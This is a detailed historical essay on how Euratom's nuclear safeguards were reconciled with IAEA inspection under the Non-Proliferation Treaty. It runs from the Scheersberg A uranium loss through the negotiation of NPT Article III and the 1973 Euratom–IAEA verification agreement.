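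The failure was mainly in controlling material in transit and leaving the Community. The uranium never reached a plant, so plant inspectors had no chance to detect the diversion. IAEA inspectors would probably have done no better, because the IAEA's 1971 model agreement reserved full safeguards for uranium pure enough to make into fuel or enrich. For yellowcake, it required only reports of exports and imports, and it exempted material traded for non-nuclear purposes, as the buyer in Wiesbaden claimed this was. The Commission tightened its rules in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976), which updated the record-keeping requirements in the light of experience, particularly on transport and commerce. The *Scheersberg A* case may have prompted the change, but that is a guess.

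Regional inspection was more clearly at fault in what happened after the loss. The Commission that decided whether to disclose the loss also employed the officials who had approved the sale without checking the buyer. One official later admitted that publicity would have made the security rules look "a little ridiculous". Other governments' intelligence services knew something of the affair but had little reason to force its disclosure. JTA reports that, according to an unnamed CIA official, the agency lost interest because neither the ship nor the cargo was American. An outside inspectorate entitled to see Euratom's accounts could have asked in 1969 where the 200 tonnes had gone. Instead, Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons negotiated with the IAEA over outside inspection while the public still knew nothing of the loss.

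## 1965–1968: The dispute over outside inspectors in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Until the mid-1960s, Euratom's American suppliers were the outsiders who most wanted to check its work. The NPT negotiations brought in the Soviet Union, which co-chaired with the United States the Geneva disarmament conference where governments drafted the treaty. The two powers had agreed on most of the main provisions by August 1967, but they needed another five months to agree on Article III, which covers safeguards.

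Two of the negotiators wrote accounts of the talks. George Bunn (2006), who wrote *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, had been chief lawyer of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which negotiated for the United States. Roland Timerbaev (1999) gave the Soviet delegation's view in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. ACDA also compiled a secret history, largely from diplomatic telegrams, and the U.S. Department of State (2018) has since released it. The accounts differ on who wrote the most important draft.

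### What each government wanted

Soviet leaders wanted IAEA inspectors in West Germany more than anywhere else. They had opposed Euratom before it existed, and in March 1957 their Foreign Ministry warned that West Germany would use it to obtain material for atomic weapons. In September 1966 the head of the Soviet delegation to the IAEA told Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, that West Germany was his government's main concern.

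The first Soviet draft of the treaty, in September 1965, had no article on safeguards. Timerbaev dates his government's support for IAEA inspection of non-nuclear-weapon states to March 1966. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors to its own civil plants, so it accepted that France, as another nuclear-weapon state, could refuse them too.

West Germany and Italy repeated the European objections of 1958 that IAEA teams could include Soviet citizens and that inspections could expose commercial secrets. They added that the treaty was discriminatory because it exempted the nuclear-weapon states' civil plants from inspection. An Italian official told the Americans that his country's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also worried that if the treaty weakened Euratom's controls, France might escape them and draw nuclear investment away from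 its neighbours.

It is hard to tell how sincere these objections were. Bunn thought West Germany and Italy also had doubts about permanently giving up the right to nuclear weapons. In February 1967 the West German negotiator Swidbert Schnippenkoetter told officials in Bonn that the best outcome would be a treaty with no safeguards article. If the treaty had to have one, he wanted equal treatment for all civil plants, fewer inspectors, and automatic instruments at key points to do much of the monitoring. But Willy Brandt, the foreign minister who did most to bring West Germany into the treaty, also complained about discrimination, so the complaint was more than a pretext for avoiding the NPT.

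Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted the treaty and would accept some inspection beyond Euratom's own. The Dutch kept proposing compromises. France did not intend to sign and had left its seat at the Geneva conference empty, but as a member of Euratom it could still obstruct an agreement. In September 1967 its foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the American ambassador that Euratom could not make an agreement with the IAEA without France, and that France would not take part. A French nuclear official, Bertrand Goldschmidt, said in Vienna a few days later that France would not object to an agreement after the treaty was signed, which left American diplomats unsure which of the two to believe.

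The American government was divided. ACDA's director, William Foster, and his deputy, Adrian Fisher, believed that the Soviet Union would never accept inspections by America's allies of one another as verification. The AEC and its supporters in Congress wanted compulsory IAEA safeguards. Officials in the State Department's European bureau, and the ambassador in Bonn, George McGhee, feared that forcing outside inspectors on West Germany would damage the alliance. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had to choose between them. He said in a television interview that he had no doubts about Euratom's safeguards, but did not know how to convince 120 other countries, some of which might want to form little "families" that inspected themselves. In 1958, Sterling Cole had also predicted that others would imitate Euratom.

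### From "equivalent" safeguards to a blank article

In August 1965 the United States proposed the first draft of Article III. It obliged countries only to "cooperate in facilitating" the use of "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards". The word "equivalent" was meant to cover Euratom's safeguards. The head of the American delegation admitted that the article did not set out precise obligations, and members of Congress who wanted compulsory inspection criticised it.

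Bunn recalled that the next American draft, in 1966, left out the article because the allies could not agree on it. According to Timerbaev, however, the American amendments of March 1966 kept the article as it was, and it disappeared only on 24 August 1967, when the two powers submitted identical drafts with a blank space under the heading for international control. Timerbaev is probably right about the date, since ACDA's history shows American officials worrying in the autumn of 1967 about going to the United Nations with "a blank article III". Bunn was writing almost forty years later and seems to have confused two drafts.

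In November 1966 the Soviet and American delegations exchanged texts in New York. Both texts now made safeguards compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states. The Soviet version named the IAEA as the inspector, while the American one required only "international" safeguards, which Euratom could claim to provide.

On 24 March 1967, Foster gave the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, a draft that took a different approach. States that already had another international inspectorate would help the IAEA verify how well that inspectorate worked. They would have three years to agree on how to do this, and if they failed, they would have to accept ordinary IAEA safeguards. Diplomats called this kind of provision a guillotine clause.

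Without the clause, the IAEA could not inspect the Euratom states until Euratom agreed to terms. The clause meant that any government that preferred full IAEA inspection could get it by stalling the talks until the deadline passed. The Soviet Union, an IAEA member, might well have done so.

Timerbaev writes that the West German coalition rejected the March draft, although Brandt thought it acceptable. Adrian Fisher's *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, sent to Rusk before talks with the allies, included another version that expressly allowed the IAEA to verify Euratom's safeguards. NATO's council approved an American draft along these lines, and by October Brandt was describing it as the furthest his government could go. The Soviet negotiators would not accept it.

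### Bookkeepers and auditors

According to Bunn, the idea behind these drafts came from ACDA's deputy director and followed the way a company's own bookkeepers keep its accounts and outside accountants check them periodically. Euratom's inspectors would be the bookkeepers, and the IAEA's would be the outside accountants. The IAEA would not repeat all of Euratom's work, but would check enough to decide whether Euratom's system was adequate.

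The analogy made it easier to imagine two inspectorates in one country, but it left open how much the auditor could do. An auditor can check a company's sums from its ledger, but he has to count some of the goods in the warehouse to confirm that they exist. In a nuclear plant, that means entering the store and measuring the plutonium, and West Germany and Italy did not want Soviet citizens to do this.

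Governments could therefore all accept "verification" while meaning different things by it. In October 1967 the United States told its allies that the right arrangement lay somewhere between duplicating Euratom's inspections and a "paper inspection of the records". The European Commission preferred something close to a paper inspection. It proposed that the IAEA verify Euratom's effectiveness "by mutually approved scientific methods", a phrase also used in the 1958 agreement between the United States and Euratom. The Commission thought the IAEA should have no more power to check Euratom than the United States had, but the AEC had already found that power too weak to be useful. ACDA saw "virtually no chance" of an agreement on the Commission's terms.

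### The draft of 1 September 1967

In May and June 1967, junior members of the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva began meeting informally. Bunn and Culver Gleysteen were the Americans, and Timerbaev and Vladimir Shustov were the Soviets. They took a boat on Lake Geneva and went up into the mountains above Montreux, where they discussed how to resume progress on Article III.

A colleague of Timerbaev's had noticed that the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, allowed its members to make multilateral or bilateral safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Timerbaev suggested that the NPT similarly let countries make their agreements "either individually or together with other States". The five Euratom countries could then negotiate as a group, through Euratom, and the Soviet Union would not have to accept a treaty that named an organisation it had opposed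 for ten years. The negotiators could leave the extent of IAEA inspection for later.

Bunn wrote a draft around this phrase, drawing on the Latin American treaty, IAEA documents, earlier American proposals and the accountant analogy. The Soviet participants asked for changes. Neither side's instructions allowed it to move from its old position. According to Bunn, the working group therefore agreed that the Americans would report the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets would report it to Moscow as an American one. Each capital would think the other had conceded, though Foster privately told Rusk the truth.

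Timerbaev gives much the same account, but adds that the plan nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, discussed the text with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Thompson called it the Roshchin plan and Gromyko called it the Foster plan, and Thompson's telegram caused much confusion in the State Department.

ACDA's history, which mentions no joint draft or trick, begins the episode on 26 August 1967, when Foster told Roshchin that an agreement between the IAEA and Euratom was unavoidable. Foster argued that Euratom owned the fissionable material in its member countries (this ownership was largely nominal) and that four of its facilities were closed even to officials of the states where they stood unless Euratom consented. Two Soviet delegates, Shustov and M.V. Antyasov, then approached Bunn and Gleysteen with a suggestion, and the Americans listed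 six things it lacked. On 1 September Roshchin offered a full text, saying he had tried to take American views into account. He and Foster each said they could not be sure their own side would approve it.

The official version does little to discredit Bunn's account. Its footnotes for these days cite the Geneva delegation's telegrams, which Bunn says disguised where the text came from. The official version even describes Thompson's meeting with Gromyko as a discussion of "the Roshchin proposal", without suggesting any misunderstanding. Timerbaev's agreement with Bunn is some evidence for Bunn's account, since Timerbaev took part in the talks, but he relied on Bunn's earlier book for some of the details.

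The telegrams show hard bargaining in the last week of August over the transition period, exports and the treatment of facilities. Antyasov, not Timerbaev, took part in it. This corrects the impression left by the memoirs that four friends solved the problem on an outing. The phrase probably dates from early summer and the rest of the text from late August.

The draft required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying their obligations under the treaty. They could conclude agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. Negotiations had to start within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and agreements had to take effect within eighteen months after that, so a country had about two years from entry into force. American officials thought the treaty would take another year and a half to enter into force, which would give Euratom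 more than three years.

### Objections from Bonn and Rome

The allies, who had not been told the secret, received the text as a Soviet proposal. The West German government called it "a considerable step backward" from the American draft. It objected, among other things, that Euratom was not a "State". A right to act "together with other States" might allow the five governments to negotiate jointly with the IAEA, but it was unclear whether it would allow Euratom to negotiate for them. The Germans also noted that the draft did not mention verifying another inspectorate's work. They thought Euratom could negotiate only about how to apply IAEA safeguards in its plants.

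They also objected to the draft's references to facilities. If the IAEA's right of inspection applied to nuclear material, its inspectors could go where the material was but would have less reason to look at anything else. A right to inspect facilities might let them see the whole plant, including equipment a company wanted to hide from competitors. Japan, which was not in Euratom, had the same worry. Roshchin countered that a country might build a plant, claim it was for export and contained no nuclear material, and so keep inspectors out. Fisher found it incredible that anyone would try this with a major industrial installation.

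Italy repeated these objections and asked for five years instead of two. Its representative also said the new text contained a guillotine, since it required IAEA safeguards and set a date. British officials disagreed and thought that the American draft had a guillotine and the Soviet one did not. The Germans replied that the deadline was not decisive for them, because the draft obliged them to bring in IAEA safeguards in any case.

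Fisher told Rusk at the beginning of October that the one question for Rusk and the president to decide was whether the United States would risk having no treaty in order to write a special agreement for Euratom into it. He believed that most countries outside Euratom would side with the Soviet Union. He also thought the IAEA would have to rely heavily on Euratom in practice, whatever the treaty required, because the NPT would greatly increase the agency's workload.

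The State Department wanted to give the Europeans more time. In Bonn, two senior figures reportedly advised Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger on 12 October to sink the treaty, and Brandt persuaded him to take a milder position. Brandt wrote to Rusk the next day that West Germany had already given up its demand that every country accept safeguards. It would accept voluntary inspection in the United States and Britain and Euratom's inspection in France, but not "double controls" at home.

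### Euratom's five principles

On 24 October the foreign ministers of the five Euratom states without nuclear weapons agreed on five principles. Their experts completed the wording three days later:

1. Safeguards under the NPT must apply to nuclear material and not to facilities.
2. In the Euratom states, these safeguards must rest on an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.
3. The agreement must follow the principle that the IAEA verifies Euratom's safeguards. The two organisations would negotiate how.
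4. Until they concluded it, the treaty's rules on supply must not affect any party's obligations to Euratom or its members.
5. Nothing in Article III, such as a time limit, may prejudice Euratom's position in the negotiation.

The fifth principle ruled out the guillotine clause, and the fourth dealt with a less obvious version of the same threat. Article III would forbid countries to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material was under the required safeguards. If Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree, the United States might have to stop delivering enriched uranium, and the Euratom countries would have to accept the IAEA's terms or let their reactors run out of fuel. Belgium asked for a written assurance that this would not happen. The Americans replied that they had always met their commitments and did not contemplate a failure. They would not put more than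 that in writing.

The five had agreed on principles because they could not agree on a text. West Germany circulated a draft, but the others did not support it, and Fisher thought it would be impossible to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Italian officials were content to let the Americans write the text and hoped the United States would give Italy credit for the result. On 31 October NATO's council took note that the United States would resume negotiations with the Soviet Union, without committing the allies to anything.

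### A sentence and a comma

Fisher gave Roshchin a new American text on 2 November. It kept the phrase "either individually or together with other States" and the timetable, but dropped the sentence extending safeguards procedures to facilities. The safeguards would still cover all nuclear material, wherever it was.

The most important change was at the beginning. The September draft had required a state to accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", while the new text required it to accept whatever safeguards its own agreement with the IAEA laid down. The IAEA would still be a party to any arrangement, but Euratom could argue that its agreement, rather than the IAEA's standard rules, determined what inspectors were allowed to do.

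Roshchin objected that the new text was evasive about what kind of safeguards would emerge. He said his government had persuaded its own allies to accept inspection on the understanding that there would be a single system. Within a week he suggested a different order of words, which Shustov and the American delegate Samuel De Palma had worked out on a personal basis. In simplified form, the two versions were:

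- **2 November:** safeguards, as set out in an agreement that accords with the IAEA's Statute and safeguards system.
- **9 November:** safeguards that accord with the IAEA's Statute and safeguards system, as set out in an agreement.

Foster wanted to accept the second version. He pointed out that the United States had expected to fall back on the words "IAEA safeguards", and that the Dutch had been willing to keep them. John Leddy, the head of the State Department's European bureau, disagreed. He argued that if the reference to the IAEA's system applied to the safeguards rather than the agreement, Euratom would have to accept that system as it stood instead of having its own inspections verified. The British thought the difference was mainly one of presentation, and that a well-placed comma might solve it.

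Rusk sided with Leddy and appealed directly to Gromyko, who received the message on 13 November. Gromyko accused the Euratom countries of blackmail and said his government did not like verification "en famille". He said Euratom could keep its inspectors, but he thought IAEA verification of their work would amount to checking papers. Thompson assured him that it would involve more than that, and remarked that the Soviet Union had once been prepared to have no inspection at all.

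A West German note of 21 November gave Gromyko's suspicion some support. Fisher read it as an attempt to define verification in a way that kept IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom countries. He told Rusk that the United States could not defend such a definition even if the Soviet Union were willing to accept it, because doing so would tell the world that the West refused inspection. As the United States understood it, Euratom's system would continue as part of a worldwide system under the IAEA.

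On 2 December, President Lyndon Johnson tried to answer the complaint about discrimination by announcing that the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Neither country was obliged to do so, and inspectors in American power stations would have done little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but Brandt welcomed the offer as a step towards equality. Four days after Johnson's speech, West Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg told NATO's council that they could accept only the November 2 text. The Netherlands was willing to accept it, while Italy still had reservations about every version.

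The Soviet Union rejected the only text that most of Euratom would accept, so two State Department officials suggested replacing Article III with a general recommendation in favour of safeguards. One of them, Philip Farley, argued that the article added little security because it covered only declared plants, a country could build a secret one, and any country that wanted a bomb could withdraw from the treaty. ACDA replied that inspection was needed more to reassure neighbours about one another than to reassure the superpowers, citing Egypt's suspicions of Israel. Many American officials regarded Article III as a "key element in the effort to curb nuclear proliferation", a phrase quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Timerbaev reports that the AEC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed dropping it.

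He presents a letter that Johnson sent Kiesinger that December as "heavy artillery", meant to make West Germany give way. In ACDA's history, the letter is a reply to a friendly one from Kiesinger, and most of it is reassurance about European integration and the trade in nuclear materials. By then West Germany had conditionally accepted the American text, and the main obstacle was in Moscow.

### January 1968

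When the negotiators returned to Geneva in January, Roshchin asked whether the November 2 text was still the best the Americans could offer. Fisher said it was. Roshchin then asked the Americans to state formally what Fisher had said in November, that safeguards under such an agreement could not "conceivably be anything other than IAEA safeguards". Washington avoided the term "IAEA safeguards" and offered instead to state that the safeguards must enable the IAEA to provide assurance that no diversion was taking place.

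Roshchin also tried to bring back the guillotine clause as an agreed interpretation. He proposed a statement that the IAEA and the Euratom countries would conclude their agreement within two years, and that after this "control of IAEA shall be applied". Fisher answered that Euratom's system would continue, as national systems would. Roshchin said his government would not object to separate systems continuing, and his statement to the conference did not include the automatic takeover.

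On 18 January 1968 the two powers submitted identical treaties containing the American text of 2 November. Leddy and Rusk seem to have been right to hold firm. Giving way in November might not even have saved time, since Roshchin later reported that Moscow had found the 9 November version unsatisfactory.

American officials believed that the Soviet government accepted the text because delay had become dangerous. Countries without nuclear weapons planned their own conference for August, and objections to the treaty were multiplying. Timerbaev adds a reason that the Americans did not mention. Officials in Moscow reasoned that France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want West Germany to have nuclear weapons either, and so had an interest in watching it closely. The Soviet government was therefore prepared to give Euratom's inspections some credit, provided that the IAEA could check the results.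 It expected IAEA inspectors to review Euratom's reports and carry out inspections of their own.

The two delegations explained Article III differently to the conference. Roshchin said that it established control by the IAEA, and he did not mention Euratom. Fisher said that the IAEA could reach an agreement with another international organisation and should make "appropriate use of existing records and safeguards", as long as it could satisfy itself that nobody had diverted material to nuclear explosives. Neither said how many inspections this would take, or whether IAEA inspectors could measure material themselves in a West German plant. Euratom and the IAEA would have to negotiate both points. The treaty set a deadline but no penalty for missing it, and the five governments could delay ratifying until they had terms they liked.

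## 1968–1973: Negotiating the agreement between Euratom and the IAEA

The five Euratom states without nuclear weapons signed the NPT in 1968 and 1969, but announced that they would not ratify it until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on inspections. Signing did not oblige them to admit IAEA inspectors, so they could turn down terms they disliked. France, their Euratom partner, caused much of the delay by refusing to let the talks begin until it had secured looser inspection for itself.

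### Signing without ratifying

The Euratom treaty requires members to show the Commission any draft agreement with outsiders that concerns Euratom's work, and the five submitted the NPT in the summer of 1968. The Commission's reply is in an annex to the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation des actes internationaux suivants* (1973), the bill in which the Belgian government asked parliament to approve the NPT and the verification agreement.

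The Commission found that the general aims of the two treaties were compatible. It was concerned about Article III because nobody yet knew what form the inspections would take. They might obstruct the free movement of nuclear material between members, or interfere with Euratom's supply rules and its own safeguards. The Commission concluded that members could legally join the NPT only if the inspections left the Euratom treaty fully in force, and that Euratom should secure this through a verification agreement with the IAEA. It asked the five to hold back their ratifications until then, and to deposit them all at the same time. At the end of July they agreed on a common declaration along these lines, and each made a similar statement when it signed.

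The five states signed the treaty on different dates. Luxembourg signed on 14 August 1968, Belgium and the Netherlands on 20 August, and Italy on 28 January 1969, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. West Germany waited until 28 November 1969, as its own declaration in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1976) confirms. Bunn dates all five signatures to 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature, while Fischer, an IAEA official, dates them all to 1969 in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*. Both accounts omit West Germany's long delay. Its government signed only after Willy Brandt, who had argued for the treaty as foreign minister, became chancellor in October 1969.

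The NPT came into force in March 1970 without the five, so its timetable for reaching an agreement with the IAEA did not yet bind them. Their absence mattered because of what they could build. That same month West Germany joined Britain and the Netherlands in a project to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and it was also starting up a pilot plant to separate plutonium. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French official who had spoken in Vienna in 1967, was chairman of the IAEA's Board by 1980. In an article that year, *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, he judged that without West Germany, Italy and Japan the treaty would have lost all its political value. The Soviet Union had wanted the treaty largely to have West Germany inspected, so it would hardly have accepted a West German signature without inspections.

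Waiting was also risky for the five, who relied on American enriched uranium and had no written promise that deliveries would continue if the talks with the IAEA failed.

### The model agreement of 1971

Before Euratom could negotiate, the IAEA needed general rules for agreements under the NPT. Governments worked these out in Vienna in 1970 and 1971, and the Board approved them as INFCIRC/153 at a special session on 20 April 1971. This was the model text for every non-nuclear-weapon state that joined the treaty, so the Euratom states had good reason to get their main points into it. The IAEA could then grant those points without appearing to make an exception.

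The most useful provision for Euratom gave credit for existing controls. INFCIRC/153 lists criteria for deciding how much routine inspection a plant needs, including whether the plant's operator is "functionally independent" of the body that checks its accounts. If a ministry both runs a reactor and keeps the national nuclear accounts, its figures for that reactor are less trustworthy than a separate office's would be. Euratom's inspectors worked for neither the companies they inspected nor any national government. Fischer explains that the criterion required the IAEA to take account of Euratom's impartial checking.

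This answered only part of the Soviet objection. Euratom's inspectors were independent of a West German fuel company, but not of the group of allies that employed them. INFCIRC/153 dealt with this by requiring the IAEA to reach its own technical conclusion. The agency had to state how much material was unaccounted for in each part of a plant over a set period, and how accurate it believed that figure to be. It could do less work where Euratom had already done some, but it could not simply repeat Euratom's findings.

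The model also set maximum amounts of routine inspection for different kinds of plant, measured in days or years of an inspector's time, so operators would know the most inspection they might face. The criteria determined how much the IAEA would do within those limits. For example, if a plant's limit were 100 inspector-days a year, good Euratom inspections might allow the IAEA to plan for 40.

Finally, under the principles in INFCIRC/153, inspectors were to follow the flow of nuclear material with instruments and other techniques at certain "strategic points", instead of moving freely through the plant. This suited companies that worried about their commercial secrets. Together with the limits on inspection, it gave the West German negotiator Swidbert Schnippenkoetter much of what he had wanted in 1967.

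Bunn argues that the five gained enough bargaining power to protect Euratom's position in INFCIRC/153 by withholding ratification. This probably helped, but Japan had not ratified either, and it had the same fears about industrial espionage. The IAEA also faced a great increase in work and needed to take account of inspections that others had already done. Euratom's influence is easiest to see in the criterion of functional independence, which suited a multinational inspectorate better than it did most national accounting offices.

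### France's price

The Commission could not open talks with the IAEA without a mandate from the Council of Ministers, where all six governments sat. France did not intend to join the NPT and would not be a party to the agreement, but its partners needed its consent to begin the talks. In return, France asked to be released from Euratom's inspections.

The French government argued that the NPT would change the nature of Euratom inspection. The Euratom treaty put all six member states on an equal footing, but the NPT set France apart from the other five. The IAEA would check Euratom's work and so influence its inspections, in French civil plants as well as West German ones. France had not signed the NPT and had no obligations to the IAEA. It therefore wanted its partners to grant it the same freedom as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

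French diplomats had said during the treaty negotiations that France would not accept IAEA safeguards on its own facilities. Nobody was proposing to send IAEA inspectors into them, since the planned agreement covered only the territory of the other five members. France had a better argument about indirect influence. Euratom had a single inspectorate and a single set of regulations, so changes that the IAEA demanded for West Germany would probably affect French plants too. But this hardly justified ending Euratom's inspections in France. The Council could have agreed that the IAEA would receive no information about French plants, and left Euratom's own work there unchanged.

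West Germany at first rejected the demand and tried to change France's mind, because it feared that exempting one member from common rules would harm European integration. France refused, and West German officials came to think that a lasting quarrel would harm integration more than the exemption would. They accepted the demand, and France agreed to let the talks begin.

The Council wrote the settlement into the introduction to the Commission's negotiating mandate. In the Council's view, once the verification agreement came into force, Euratom's right of inspection and its rules on declarations and record-keeping would apply only to the peaceful materials and installations that each member declared to the Commission. The five non-nuclear-weapon members would have to declare all the material that the NPT placed under safeguards. A nuclear-weapon state would have to declare only what was already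 subject to control under an agreement with another country or an international organisation, or under a promise it had made voluntarily.

France thus obtained only a partial release. If a French electricity company ran one reactor on American fuel and another on French uranium, Euratom would still inspect the first, because it had promised the United States that it would, but would inspect the second only if France had voluntarily accepted controls there. Under the 1957 treaty, Euratom was entitled to inspect both. France had already kept Euratom's inspectors out of its military plants, and it could now cite the Council's agreement if it wanted to keep them out of part of its civil industry.

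The partners attached conditions. France declared that it would seek no industrial or economic advantage from its special position, and any member state or the Commission could ask the Council to examine a case in which it seemed to be gaining one. The mandate set no penalty, so these terms protected competitors only if France cooperated. The Council and the Commission would also reconsider the whole question if the situation created by the NPT changed.

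The settlement was an opinion of the Council and did not amend the Euratom treaty. Euratom safeguards also continued in France. In October 1977, the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision giving guidelines to the Commission for the negotiation* (1977) still referred to them, including on material that the IAEA would not check. France's most important gain was its partners' acceptance that, outside its international commitments, it could decide how much of its civil industry Euratom inspected.

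### The mandate

The Council adopted the mandate on 20 September 1971, according to the Belgian bill, which prints the full text. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Note to the Executive Management of Foreign Affairs on Euratom Verification Agreement* (1971), which contains the Council's directives, has the same date. The American Society of International Law's reprint, *Agreement on Safeguards Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1973), gives 20 December instead. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the negotiations had begun in November.

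The Commission would lead a delegation that included representatives of the five, and it could use INFCIRC/153 as a starting point if it obtained changes to suit Euratom. The IAEA was to verify the results of Euratom's system, taking account of how well it worked, and to avoid needless repetition. The IAEA should receive only the information about installations that it needed for this. The Council also wanted the amount of inspection to reflect Euratom's multinational character.

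Before the talks began, the Europeans had given up the idea of a paper inspection. The negotiating mandate allowed IAEA inspectors to make spot checks inside nuclear plants, as long as Euratom inspectors accompanied them. The Commission and the country concerned would have to approve each inspector, which would let them keep out Soviet citizens. The negotiators could now concentrate on how often the IAEA inspectors would come and what they would do.

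### From November 1971 to July 1972

Talks opened on 8 November 1971 and ended on 21 July 1972, after seven rounds. West Germany wanted to keep the IAEA's influence over Euratom as small as possible, but it also pushed for an early signing date. The United States and the Soviet Union were both pressing it to finish the talks and ratify the NPT. Brandt's government was also trying to improve relations with the Soviet Union and its allies, a policy known as Ostpolitik, and West German membership of the NPT was one of the conditions for easing tension in Europe. The longer West Germany used its ratification as a bargaining tool, the more it put that policy at risk.

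The Europeans accepted a regular IAEA presence in their plants and agreed to send the agency monthly accounts and share Euratom's inspection plans in advance. The limits on the IAEA's work would apply only while Euratom met its commitments. In exceptional circumstances, the IAEA could carry out special inspections after consulting Euratom. The Commission had to rewrite its safeguards regulations to comply.

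The IAEA agreed to carry out its routine inspections at the same time as some of Euratom's, and to rely on watching Euratom's inspectors where this was enough for its purposes. In 1971–1972, according to a European Commission paper (1979), the two sides also worked out rules for calculating how many days each inspectorate would spend at a plant. The IAEA accepted Euratom itself as a party to the agreement, and the five states did not have to set up national accounting systems.

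The IAEA made another concession, on shipments. Nuclear material could move without formalities between the Community countries that were parties to the agreement. For shipments to nuclear-weapon members of the Community, the IAEA gave up direct checks and accepted a notice from Euratom, followed by a confirmation after the transfer. This was convenient for industry, but if a West German company reported sending plutonium to France, the IAEA could not visit the French plant to check that it had arrived and had to trust Euratom's confirmation. Euratom had handled a missing receipt badly in 1968, after the cargo of the *Scheersberg A* was lost, but the loss was still secret.

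Two later accounts differ on what Euratom had gained. Goldschmidt recalls that the five had wanted Euratom's safeguards to count as equal to the IAEA's, so that they would be exempt from IAEA safeguards. In his view, the only concession they received was that Euratom would be treated as equivalent to a national accounting system, and the IAEA verifies the work of such systems everywhere. The Belgian government told its parliament that the agreement was between two organisations with powers of control, whereas an ordinary agreement was between a controller and a controlled party.

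Goldschmidt is more accurate on the main question, because the IAEA kept the right to reach its own conclusion and Euratom had no corresponding right to judge the IAEA. The Belgian ministers were also trying to persuade a parliament to approve the text. But Goldschmidt's description fits the NPT better than the later agreement, since few national accounting offices could have obtained such detailed limits on IAEA inspections.

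### Signature, ratification and entry into force

The Council approved the agreement on 20 September 1972, and the IAEA's Board followed within two days. The parties had expected to conclude it by the end of the year, but Euratom's delegation refused to sign until more was settled. The agreement left many practical details to a confidential document for each plant, called a facility attachment, and negotiators began work on these only in the second half of September. Euratom wanted the attachments for at least its most important plants before signing, so that companies could see what inspection would involve before their governments were committed, and so that the IAEA could not later use the agreement's general wording to ask for more.

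Denmark and Ireland joined the Community in January 1973. Both had already ratified the NPT and made their own agreements with the IAEA, which the new agreement would replace. On 22 March the Council made some formal changes to the text so that the two countries could sign with the others. Ralf Dahrendorf signed for Euratom and Sigvard Eklund, the Director General, signed for the IAEA in Brussels on 5 April. Eklund said that the agreement would bring more than half the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons under NPT safeguards. Reuters (1973), which filmed the ceremony, reported that the controls would apply to every Community member except Britain and France.

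The five took two more years to ratify the NPT. The Belgian government sent its bill to parliament in August 1973, and West Germany completed its domestic approval in 1974. According to Goldschmidt, members of parliament in West Germany and Italy worried at length that the treaty would handicap their industries. Their competitors included companies in France, which was outside the treaty. In 1975 France promised to follow the NPT's rules in its nuclear exports, which Goldschmidt says removed one of the last obstacles.

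Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all deposited their ratifications on 2 May 1975, as the Commission had asked in 1968. West Germany attached a declaration that neither the treaty nor its safeguards should put West German nuclear companies at a disadvantage abroad. It also stressed the "vital importance" of the American and British offers to accept safeguards on their own civil plants, and hoped that other nuclear-weapon states would do the same.

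The verification agreement still could not take effect, because Euratom's regulations dated from before 1960 and did not cover its new obligations to the IAEA. The Commission adopted Regulation 3227/76 in October 1976 to replace them. The need to put the agreement into effect is a better-documented reason for the new rules than the *Scheersberg A* affair. The regulation came into force in January 1977, and the agreement took effect later that year. On 16 March, Lord Strabolgi, answering for the British government in the House of Lords, said that the Euratom states without nuclear weapons had arranged for the agreement to take effect (Hansard, 1977). Britain had signed a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in September 1976.

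Two weeks after its partners ratified the NPT, France had told them it was also prepared to negotiate an agreement. It insisted that the IAEA check only what France chose to submit, with no "direct or indirect repercussions" on anything else. The French government presented the resulting agreement to parliament for approval in October 1980 (Sénat, *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre la France*, 1980).

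## April 1973: What the agreement says and how it divides the inspections

The 98 articles of the verification agreement follow the IAEA's model, INFCIRC/153, and give Euratom most of the duties that a national government would otherwise have. The main addition is a Protocol of 25 articles, which divides the inspections between the Euratom and IAEA inspectorates. The IAEA published both in September 1973 in *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany…*. They came into force on 21 February 1977, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*.

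### The basic promises

In Article 1, the seven states accept safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", which in practice means mainly uranium and plutonium. The promise covers each state's own territory and any nuclear activity it controls abroad.

The word "peaceful" leaves a gap, because the NPT forbids these states to make nuclear explosives but allows some other military uses of nuclear energy, such as driving warships. Under Article 14, a government that wanted to fuel a submarine could take enriched uranium out of safeguards for as long as the submarine used it. It would have to promise not to make explosives from the uranium, keep the IAEA informed of the total amount, and agree with the IAEA on timing and reporting. The IAEA could not ask for secret information about the submarine or claim a right to approve it. Other agreements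 that follow the IAEA's model contain the same gap, so it was not a privilege for Euratom.

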